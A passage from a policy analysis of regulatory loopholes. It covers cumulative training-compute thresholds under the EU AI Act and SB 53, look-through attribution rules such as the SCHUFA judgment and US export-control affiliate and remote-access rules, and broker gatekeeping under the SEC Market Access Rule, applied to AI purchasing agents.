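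## Counting computing power across stages of training

An official classifying the hiring package has to judge what its components do together. For the largest AI models, legislators instead chose a measure that a provider can add up, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. But developers train models in stages, and one company may continue work that another began, so someone who checks each stage or company separately can miss a large total.

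### Why regulators count operations

Training usually begins with a long pre-training run on a large body of general data, which gives the model its broad abilities. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected data. Researchers have found fairly predictable relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation used in training and the model's performance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes thresholds based on these relationships as a simple but imprecise way to identify potentially dangerous models.

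A developer can also estimate the number before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an approximation for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^24 operations. The developer can also estimate C by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed, would take about 23 days to perform 10^25 operations.

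A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety practices of leading AI developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and applies its heaviest duties only to companies whose revenue also exceeds a set amount.

### Later stages by the same provider

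Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. It is therefore an aggregation rule, which adds up the computation from every stage of training the same model, with no time limit. The Act's recitals mention pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model produces), but only when these happen "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after release does not count.

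The European Commission rejects that reading. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release. Its guidelines are not binding, and a court could prefer the recital's narrower wording, but Article 51 does not contain that limit.

For example, a provider might spend 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and then add three stages of 10^24 each. The total rises to 9 × 10^24, then to exactly 10^25, and finally to 1.1 × 10^25. Because Article 51 requires more than 10^25, the model crosses the threshold only at the last stage, although no single stage exceeds it.

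The Commission expects a provider to estimate the total computation for all stages before the main training run starts, when the provider plans its budget and reserves its chips. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be months before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its computation and notify the Commission once it knows that the total will pass the threshold. EU procurement law requires a similar advance estimate, but an AI project can keep growing for years after the first estimate.

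The count need not be as exact as in the example, because the Commission accepts any estimate that the provider honestly believes to be accurate within 30%. If the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 is within that margin but below the threshold. The provider must document its method and assumptions, so an official can at least ask why an estimate was low. A stricter rule could require the provider to replace the estimate with a measured total after each stage, since by then it has the records of its chips.

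Under an earlier draft, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), some large changes by the same provider would have produced a distinct model, so a provider might have claimed that each new model started a new count of computing power. The final version avoids this by treating everything after the pre-training run as one model.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline throughout such a model's lifecycle. Under that broad definition, a provider that keeps improving an old model seems to keep the 2027 deadline for the new work too, unless it starts another large pre-training run.

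SB 53 also counts computing power cumulatively, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, the model would cross California's threshold at the same stage. SB 53's rule improves on that of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that SB 1047 apparently counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold, so it would have missed a model that crossed the threshold through fine-tuning.

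### Which operations count

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. If it combines the weights (the learned parameters) of two existing models, it must count the training of both. If each of those models took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the merged model's total is at least 1.2 × 10^25.

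Providers may leave out computation for safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can access. They may also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation, in which a developer trains a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of an existing one. This omission matters most, because the parent may account for much of what the new model can do.

The definition of a lifecycle may partly make up for this. The Commission cites distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and says it therefore understands "model" broadly. If a provider distils its own model, an official could argue that the distilled model belongs to the parent's lifecycle, and that the parent's duties cover it whatever its own compute count. The guidelines do not spell this out, and another worked example would help.

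### Changes by another company

The Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be the provider of the modified model if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

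The second example begins with a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. Another company modifies it three times, using 4 × 10^24 operations each time.

| Change | Operations | Share of the original | Running total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 × 10^24 | 13% | 4 × 10^24 | 13% |
| Second | 4 × 10^24 | 13% | 8 × 10^24 | 27% |
| Third | 4 × 10^24 | 13% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% |

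Each change is well below a third, but together they exceed it. The outcome depends on whether the changes count together, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission did not specify this. The law firm still advises modifiers to track their changes, because the Act measures training compute cumulatively and the Commission strongly emphasizes the lifecycle.

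The better reading is that the changes should be added together. The Commission's reason for the test is that a modification of this size probably changes the model in ways the original provider could not foresee, which is equally true if the work is done in three stages. The Commission could reach this result without a new rule, because the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of that. Companies would still benefit from having this in writing.

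A good clause would add up the computation used for every change that the same company makes to the same line of development, and compare the total with the computation used for the original model. If the company instead measured each change against the latest version, the shares would fall from 13.3% to 11.8% and then 10.5%, and might never reach a third. However, the clause should not add up separate variants. If a company makes three products from the same unmodified original, using 4 × 10^24 operations for each, each product adds only about 13% to the original's computation.

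The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. The AI Office's draft had proposed an absolute limit of about 3 × 10^24 operations for models with systemic risk, which the first change alone would have exceeded. The final test raised the limit for this model to 10^25 operations, so it matters more whether smaller changes are counted together.

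If a modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A single change of 4 × 10^24 would exceed it. Two companies making identical changes could therefore have different duties because only one of them knew how much computation the original took. This may happen fairly often. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes the computational resources used in the documentation that providers keep for the authorities, but not in the information they must give to companies building on the model. Requiring providers to disclose the total to anyone who may modify the model would remove most of the problem.

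There is also a gap just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The second company does not meet the one-third test, because it used only 31% of the original amount, and the first does not have to count work that it neither did nor commissioned. Under the draft guidelines, the two amounts counted together if the modifier knew the original's total or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's systemic risk. The final guidelines have no such rule for modifiers, and restoring it would close the gap. The gap is narrow for a single change, since a model of up to 10^25 operations can grow by at most a third, to about 1.33 × 10^25, without meeting the test. SB 53 leaves a similar gap, because it applies to developers that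 have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model.

These problems are mostly theoretical for now, since the Commission said in 2025 that few modifications reached the one-third limit. If a modifier stays below the limit, Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for the modified model, and suggests that providers require modifiers by contract to report changes. Those reports would also supply the figures needed to add changes together.

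### Corrections for methods that save computation

Adding up every stage does not help if a developer can get the same capabilities from fewer operations. Pistillo and Villalobos propose corrections for four such cases. They discuss both the AI Act and Executive Order 14110, a US order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so their proposals for it are now useful only as models for other laws.

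| Method | Estimated effect | Proposed correction | European Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A measurable gain at about 14.4% of the original computation | Count it once it exceeds 15%, in one stage or in total | The provider counts all of it; another company applies the one-third test |
| Reusing a model to train another | Up to about 10 times less computation | Cover the new model if its parent was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | The parent's training does not count in distillation |
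| Expanding a trained model with new parameters | 20% to 76% less computation | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious | The earlier training counts, with no adjustment for savings |
| More computation when the model is used | 100 to 1,000 times more per request can replace about 100 times as much training | Convert the excess into training operations and add it | No adjustment |

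The fine-tuning rule is the most useful, mainly because of the words "in one instance or in the aggregate". They settle the question Orrick later raised about the Commission's test. In the second example, the first change would stay below 15%, but the second would bring the total to 27%. Pistillo and Villalobos derived their figure from published data on language models, calculating that a developer needs 14.4% more training computation to reduce a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement they could reliably distinguish from chance. They wanted to spare regulators tracking tens of thousands of minor adaptations, which typically use less than 1% of the original computation. That is a good reason to exempt small changes by outsiders. A provider already knows how much computation it has used on its own model, so the EU's simpler rule of counting everything works better for a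 provider's own changes.

For reused models, covering a new model whenever its parent was above the threshold is more convincing than lowering the threshold. An official would only need to know which model the developer started from, and would not have to estimate how much computation reusing it saved. The rule should also apply to parents that the developer never released. It could cover too much, since a tiny model that can only sort emails may have a very large parent, so the developer should be able to show that the new model lacks the parent's broad capabilities.

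The remaining corrections depend on numbers that are too uncertain to write into law. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. Many of the experiments used small language models that were already old in 2025. Savings from expansion could be anywhere from 20% to 76%, so the equivalent threshold could be anywhere from 8 × 10^24 down to 2.4 × 10^24. A fixed discount would overstate the capabilities of some models and understate those of others.

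Computation at the time of use is even harder to count. Whoever runs the model can change the amount from one request to the next, so the provider cannot include it in an estimate before training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. Their worked example of a conversion mistakenly treats a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations per request as a thousandfold increase, when it is ten-thousandfold. They also doubt that many developers would use this method to avoid a threshold, because it makes every request more expensive. A regulator would do better to require the provider to test the model at the highest level of computation per request that it offers customers.

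### Computation as a first filter

Critics object that computation is a poor measure of risk. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Sara Hooker, who argues that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its total training computation, and Sandra Wachter, who warns that a threshold encourages providers to stay below it without making their models less dangerous. California's governor raised a similar doubt when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether the law should consider a system's actual risks instead. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the one-third test may miss modifications that need little computation but substantially alter a model's risks.

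The objection is sound if the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, but the AI Act uses it only to select which models the Commission looks at first. A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can present evidence that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission will not accept that safeguards have made a highly capable model harmless, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

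The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. As with platforms under the Digital Markets Act, it does not have to prove splitting. Designation is a better remedy than any multiplier for a distilled model with a low compute count and a very capable parent model.

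But designation cannot replace an accurate count. A provider that crosses the threshold has duties from that moment and can be fined for failing to notify the Commission, while a designated provider's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision. A provider that keeps its count low therefore delays its duties, even if the Commission designates the model later. Designation also does little for the second example, because the original model already carries systemic risk and the open question is who must assess the changes.

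The Commission only recently gained the means to check these counts. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The Digital Omnibus did not delay this part of the Act, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

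The European Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. As of early December 2026, no revision of the threshold or the 2025 guidelines is known.

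Raising the threshold to California's 10^26 would spare the Commission from reviewing many models that are no longer among the most advanced. The presumption would also no longer cover either model in the examples, so the Commission would have to designate them if it still considered them risky. The higher threshold would not settle whether three changes by one company count as one, because the one-third test depends on the size of the original model unless the modifier has to use the fallback.

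## Attributing an action to the party behind it

Adding orders together catches a company that places five orders of 8,400 euros, but not one that has an outside agent place a single order for 42,000 euros, because the company itself has ordered nothing. A look-through rule solves this by attributing an intermediary's action to the party behind it.

Deciding who counts as being behind an action is difficult. Courts and legislators have looked at who influenced the decision, who asked for the work, where someone uses the result, whether a party has taken on a new role, and who owns whom. An operator that avoids attribution under one of these tests may still face it under another.

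### Influence over the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. It compares each person with others who have similar characteristics and sends the score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

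The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. Her case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

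On SCHUFA's account, two different companies each carried out one part of an automated decision. The agency had automated the assessment but had not refused anyone a loan. The lender had refused the loan, but could say that it had only consulted a score and that an employee had made the final choice.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this account in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It considered each condition of Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its recitals use the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated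 decision.

The judges supported this reading by pointing to the risk of circumvention. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 even though its score largely determined who got a loan. OQ would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to share the information it held, and the lender, which might have had that duty, generally would not have had the information. The routed purchase likewise separates the party that has the duty from the party that acts.

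This is an effect test, because nobody had to show that SCHUFA and the banks had divided the work to escape the law. Under it, SCHUFA may not produce such scores unless one of the exceptions applies. The judgment did not end credit scoring in Germany, because a national statute might authorise it. However, the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that statute, which regulates the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU did not clear the lenders either, since their refusals might also be automated decisions.

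The test's weak point is measuring how strongly a lender relies on the score. If a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score determines the outcome. If it refuses 600 and lends to the other 400 after an employee has read their payslips, the score still matters a great deal, but it is less clear that the score is itself the decision. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and only information when it sends it to another, and SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

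In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of when automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that a contract can require an automated decision even if a human could have made it. That would widen an exception without reversing the Court's reading of "decision". As of early December 2026, the proposal is not known to have become law.

### Use in the EU

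A company can also route work through another country. Under Article 2(1)(c), the AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* explains that legislators partly wanted to stop organisations from sending EU data to AI systems abroad and receiving the output. If the retailer hiring store managers has a foreign firm rank the applicants, the Act covers that firm, even if all its staff and computers are outside the EU.

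The foreign firm acquires duties of its own, which the retailer does not take over, so this is not quite attribution. In some circumstances the foreign firm must also appoint a representative in the EU. But the effect is similar, because sending the work abroad no longer takes it outside the law.

A provider can easily meet the trigger by accident. Slaughter and May give the example of someone generating content in India that another person shares on social media in the EU, which could bring the original provider under the Act. The recital that explains the rule refers to output intended for use in the EU, but Article 2(1)(c) itself requires only that the output be used there. In its transparency guidelines, the Commission has since said that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough on its own. Slaughter and May object that providers still don't know how to prove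 that a use was unauthorised, since other guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of service may not be sufficient. They expect some providers to delay or withhold features in Europe.

That uncertainty is a problem mainly for providers that no longer know who uses their output. A foreign firm that emails a ranked list to the retailer could hardly claim that the retailer's use of it was unforeseeable.

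### Acting on someone's behalf

Several of the AI Act's high-risk uses concern public authorities. A police force could try to avoid the rules by having a private firm run the system, so the Act also covers systems used on an authority's behalf. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that this wording is meant to prevent circumvention when a provider markets a system only to private parties even though the risk to fundamental rights is the same.

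Under the draft, a private party acts on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated all or part of an activity to it or has asked for its support in specific cases. It does not if it acts voluntarily or to meet its own legal obligations. The Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its duty under EU law to look for money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading.

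If the police asked the same firm to run the same software on one client's accounts, the answer would probably change. The test therefore depends on the request, not on the software or on who benefits. That makes it fairly easy to apply, but a government that wants the results can get around it by imposing a general duty on private firms to look for something and report it. Under the test, those firms will then be acting on their own behalf.

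### Taking on the provider's role

As the European Commission summarises Article 25(1), intermediaries such as distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties may also take on a provider's duties in three situations: when they put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, when they substantially modify such a system in a way that leaves it high-risk, or when they change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

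Suppose the retailer licenses a general office assistant whose provider has clearly ruled out its use in recruitment, then configures it to rank job applicants. Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. Without that rule, the original provider could say that it never intended this use, and the retailer could say that it was only a user.

Slaughter and May call the rule a creative way to fill a gap, but see "a degree of legal fiction" in it. Many of a provider's duties depend on knowing or controlling the system, and the retailer may do neither. For example, it cannot easily document training data it has never seen. The original provider normally has to help, but under Article 25(2) it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer could then have all the duties and very little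 of the information it needs to perform them. This is harsh, but it gives the retailer a good reason to read the licence before turning a system into a high-risk one.

Slaughter and May also ask whether merely using a system for a new high-risk purpose counts as changing its purpose. If it does not, an employee could paste forty CVs into the assistant and ask for a ranking without changing the system's purpose, and the article would not cover the easiest way to misuse the system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should address this question.

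The rule on names and trademarks could even help a developer avoid its duties. A developer might let a distributor with few assets sell the system under the distributor's own name, which would make the distributor the provider. Under Article 25, this change does not depend on whether the distributor can do a provider's job. A drafter who borrows the rule should have the developer and the new provider share the duties, at least until the new provider has shown that it can perform them.

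### Ownership

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other parties it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send these parties many American goods, including advanced chips. The list used to cover a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless the department listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary abroad and buy through it.

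According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the department had to keep publishing new rules to add such affiliates, and their owners could always create more. In September 2025 the department issued the affiliates rule, which covers any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The US Treasury had long used the same threshold for sanctions, so many exporters already knew how to apply it.

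The notice gives an example of a chain of ownership. Company A owns 35% of Company C, and Company B owns 15%. Both A and B are on the list, so together they hold exactly 50% of C, which is enough to restrict it. C owns 50% of Company D. Because C is restricted, its whole stake in D counts, and D is restricted as well. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, says the calculation "resets" at each level.

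The table adds one more company to the chain and includes a case where B owns slightly less of C. The financial share is the listed parties' stake, calculated by multiplying the percentages along the chain.

| Company | Owners | Listed parties' financial share | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 35%, B 15% | 50% | Yes |
| D | C 50% | 25% | Yes |
| E | D 50% | 12.5% | Yes |
| C, if B sells 1% | A 35%, B 14% | 49% | No |
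| D, if B has sold 1% and C owns all of D | C 100% | 49% | No |

The reset stops a listed company from diluting its stake by adding layers. If exporters multiplied the percentages instead, one extra company in the chain would be enough to escape restriction. But the reset produces odd results. E is restricted even though listed parties have only an eighth of the financial interest in it, while the last company is unrestricted even though they have almost half. B could free C, D and E at once by selling 1% of C to a friendly outsider.

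The department has tried to limit this. It treats a large minority stake or overlapping board members as a "red flag" that an exporter must investigate, and it can still list a company by name if listed parties own less than half of it. However, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, control through board seats or management rights does not automatically restrict a company. Listing a subsidiary also does not restrict its parent, according to Kharon. The rule does not apply to companies in the United States.

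The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that the bureau has extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule, which will return after that date unless the bureau acts again. Kharon quotes the bureau's guidance that, during the suspension, using a company as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed party would probably still be a violation. Exporters therefore face the older question of what a subsidiary is actually doing, which is harder to answer than what percentage of it a listed party owns.

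### Renting computing power through an intermediary

A Chinese company can train a model by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, without owning the chips or any part of the data centre. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department statement that a new rule is designed to stop companies from circumventing the department's restrictions this way. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

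A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to or for certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The limit corresponds to about 760 chips that each perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

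The words "to or for" broaden the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it also covers customers that train or provide models for the restricted companies. An independent cloud company in Singapore could therefore be covered even if no Chinese company owns any shares in it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule applies to indirect access through an intermediary, and to chips already in a data centre if its operator later starts providing the restricted service.

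The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, meaning those that share resources or workloads. A company that rents 11 million units from each of three unlinked data centres seems to stay below the limit at each, although it has 33 million in total. To close this gap, the department would have to count by customer, but no single data centre would have the figures for a customer's total.

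### Company groups in state AI laws

Under California's SB 53, the heaviest duties apply to a developer of the largest models if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries. A group with $3 billion in revenue therefore cannot avoid those duties by moving its model to a subsidiary with $40 million in revenue.

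This test covers parents and sister companies as well as subsidiaries, and an owner cannot escape it just by selling down to 49%, but the parties may have to argue about who controls whom. SB 53 seems to leave a gap, because it adds up the group's revenue but not its computation. If two sister companies each used 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, neither would have used more than 10^26 itself. A court might attribute one company's training to the other, particularly if a common parent planned both stages, but the statute would be clearer if it counted affiliates' computation too.

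A clause in SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have told courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable under two conditions. The companies had to have purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and that structure had to be likely to obstruct a court order or the recovery of penalties or damages. The clause would have applied only after someone sued. SB 53 has no such clause. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows SB 53 in measuring revenue across affiliates and is not known to contain one either.

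### Who answers for the outside agent's order

None of these laws governs equipment orders, but a drafter could adapt any of them to the routed purchase. The table shows whether the company or the outside agent's operator would be responsible for the 42,000-euro order under each test.

| Test | The company | The outside agent's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Yes, if its request settled what to buy | Yes, if its agent made the choice and the company simply accepted it |
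| Place of use | No, this test adds nothing for the company | Yes, if the company uses the machines where the rule applies |
| Delegation | Yes, if it asked for the order | No |
| Change of role | Yes, if it set up a general assistant to buy equipment | Yes, if it rebranded someone else's agent as its own purchasing service |
| Ownership | Only if the two firms belong to the same group | Only if the two firms belong to the same group |

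Delegation is the best basis for holding the company responsible. The company's agent sent a request and the outside agent acted on it, so the record of that request may be all the evidence a controller needs. The order then counts as the company's own, and a human must review it before the company's agent sends the request. Influence is harder to establish. If the request was "buy these five machines from this supplier", the company plainly made the decision, but if it was "find us equipment for a packing line", the outside agent chose the machines, though the company still decided to spend the money.

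The company could try to escape a delegation test by having the outside firm buy the machines on its own account and then resell them to the company. If the dealer already had the machines in stock, it acted for itself, and the company's purchase is an order that needs the usual review. The main risk is that the company records a resale as something else, such as five monthly service fees of 8,400 euros. A rule could therefore cover any arrangement through which the company obtains the equipment at another party's expense and then pays for it.

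An outside agent may also pass the request to a second agent, which passes it to a third. The company's influence could weaken at each step if every agent adds its own choices, much as a financial share shrinks along a chain of companies. A delegation test should work like the reset in the affiliates rule. If the second agent acts for the first and the first acts for the company, the second acts for the company too.

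The company might combine routing with splitting by asking five outside agents to place one order each. A controller then has to attribute the orders to the company before adding them up, because each agent's total is only 8,400 euros, while the company's total is 42,000. The affiliates rule similarly adds A's and B's stakes together before comparing the total with 50%.

### The burden on innocent intermediaries

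Look-through rules burden many firms that aren't helping anyone evade the rules. In Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*, the former Commerce official Thea Kendler warned that the affiliates rule requires new checks even from companies that are outside sensitive industries and do no business with China. She doubted that small and medium-sized firms could manage them. Joseph Hoefer, whose firm represents technology companies, feared that American businesses would be busy tracking down ownership records while competitors moved ahead.

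The Federal Register notice acknowledges that checking ownership can take longer than looking up a name, especially for a privately held company. It estimates that extending the Entity List in this way will add only 170 licence applications a year. That figure leaves out most of the burden, because an exporter that investigates 2,000 customers and finds no listed owners files no application.

The affiliates rule is also strict, so an exporter can break it without knowing who owned the customer. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) explains that lack of knowledge may reduce the penalty but is not a complete defence. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an applicable exception. An affiliate can ask the department to exclude it from the rule if it poses no significant risk of passing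 goods to its listed owner.

This strictness is arguably reasonable, because if liability depended only on knowledge, the exporter that asked the fewest questions would be the safest. But strict liability can punish a small firm that asked every sensible question and received a forged answer.

The rule on renting computing power is better balanced. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows of the restricted use, but it is expected to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide them, Katten warns that the supplier is presumed to know. A supplier can therefore rely on not knowing only if it has asked and received a satisfactory answer.

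For AI purchasing, the company and the outside operator need different treatment. The company should not be able to argue that it didn't know what its agent requested, because its own records show this, although an honest mistake could still reduce the penalty. The outside operator may receive thousands of requests a day and have no idea that one customer's agent holds a conditional certificate.

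The operator should be liable only if it knew that the order needed a review or ignored a clear sign that it did. To show that it acted carefully, its agent could ask each business customer whether the order needs human approval and record the answer, which takes software almost no time. If the customer's agent falsely answers no, the operator has a defence, and the customer's conduct is evasion rather than avoidance.

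## Certified gatekeepers and the records they keep

A controller using a look-through rule to catch the routed purchase has to connect the outside agent's order to the company, often after the machines have arrived. The controller may have to find out who really made a decision, as in the SCHUFA case, or who owns whom. A regulator can avoid much of this work by requiring every action of a certain kind to pass through a gatekeeper, a certified party that must check the action in advance and is accountable if it fails to. The gatekeeper checks the order no matter who is behind it.

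A well-documented model is the Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. By then, computers were placing orders for shares far faster than anyone could read them.

### From customer to broker to exchange

US exchanges accept orders only from their members, who must be registered brokers or dealers (brokers, for short). A fund that wants to buy shares therefore needs a broker. Each order carries the broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier.

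Some customers sent their orders through the broker's computers, which could stop a bad order before it reached the exchange. Others had "sponsored access", which let them send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, so the broker might never see the trades. If nobody checked those orders before they arrived, traders called the arrangement unfiltered or "naked" access.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the notice adopting the rule, cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily US share trading. Lime Brokerage put the range at 10% to 38%. The notice also lists accidents. In September 2008, a single firm's erroneous orders sent Google's shares down by as much as 93% before the exchange cancelled trades. A year later, Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million because another broker trading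 through it had far exceeded its credit limits.

The SEC calculated how fast such a loss could grow. If a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes before anyone noticed. On 6 May 2010, after the SEC had proposed the rule but before adopting it, US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. The SEC cited the episode to show how quickly prices could move, but did not blame it on naked access.

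Brokers were already responsible for these trades, which gave them a reason to install checks, and some refused to offer naked access. But the SEC feared that competition would push those brokers to offer it, and a broker's liability does little for other investors once a flood of mistaken orders has reached the market.

### The checks before a trade

Under the rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker must run automated checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks must confirm that the order comes from a person or account the broker has approved, that the customer may trade the security, and that the order complies with any legal requirement that applies before it is entered, such as a trading halt. The system must reject orders that would take the customer over a preset credit limit, as well as apparent mistakes such as duplicates and implausible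 prices. The SEC's example of a mistake is someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after a trade.

The credit limit aggregates all of a customer's orders, and the SEC requires brokers to count orders when customers enter them, not when the exchange executes them. Otherwise a fast program could commit several times its limit before the first results came back. Some strategies involve many orders that never lead to a trade, so a broker may count open orders at a discount if a reasonable model supports the discount.

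A customer may trade on several exchanges at once, which makes a running total hard to keep, so the SEC lets a broker divide the customer's limit among them. A broker that gives a customer a limit of $1 million across five exchanges can set a limit of $200,000 at each. It may not raise one limit on the grounds that another is unused, because it must assume that the customer has reached the limit on every other exchange. A company whose agent buys through five unconnected platforms could likewise divide its allowance of unreviewed spending into just under 2,000 euros for each. Even the first order for 8,400 euros would then need a review. This method keeps the total within the limit but can leave some of the allowance unused, and a company with one shared counter doesn't need it.

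The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It can buy the software from a supplier that is independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may adjust the settings. The SEC objected that a customer in charge of its own limits "in effect, would be policing itself". The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

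The SEC took care to put a gatekeeper on every path. Some private trading systems admitted subscribers who were not brokers, so the SEC made the systems' operators check those subscribers' orders. It also avoided requiring repeated full checks of the same order. A broker that just forwards an already checked order to another exchange with a better price only has to look for mistakes.

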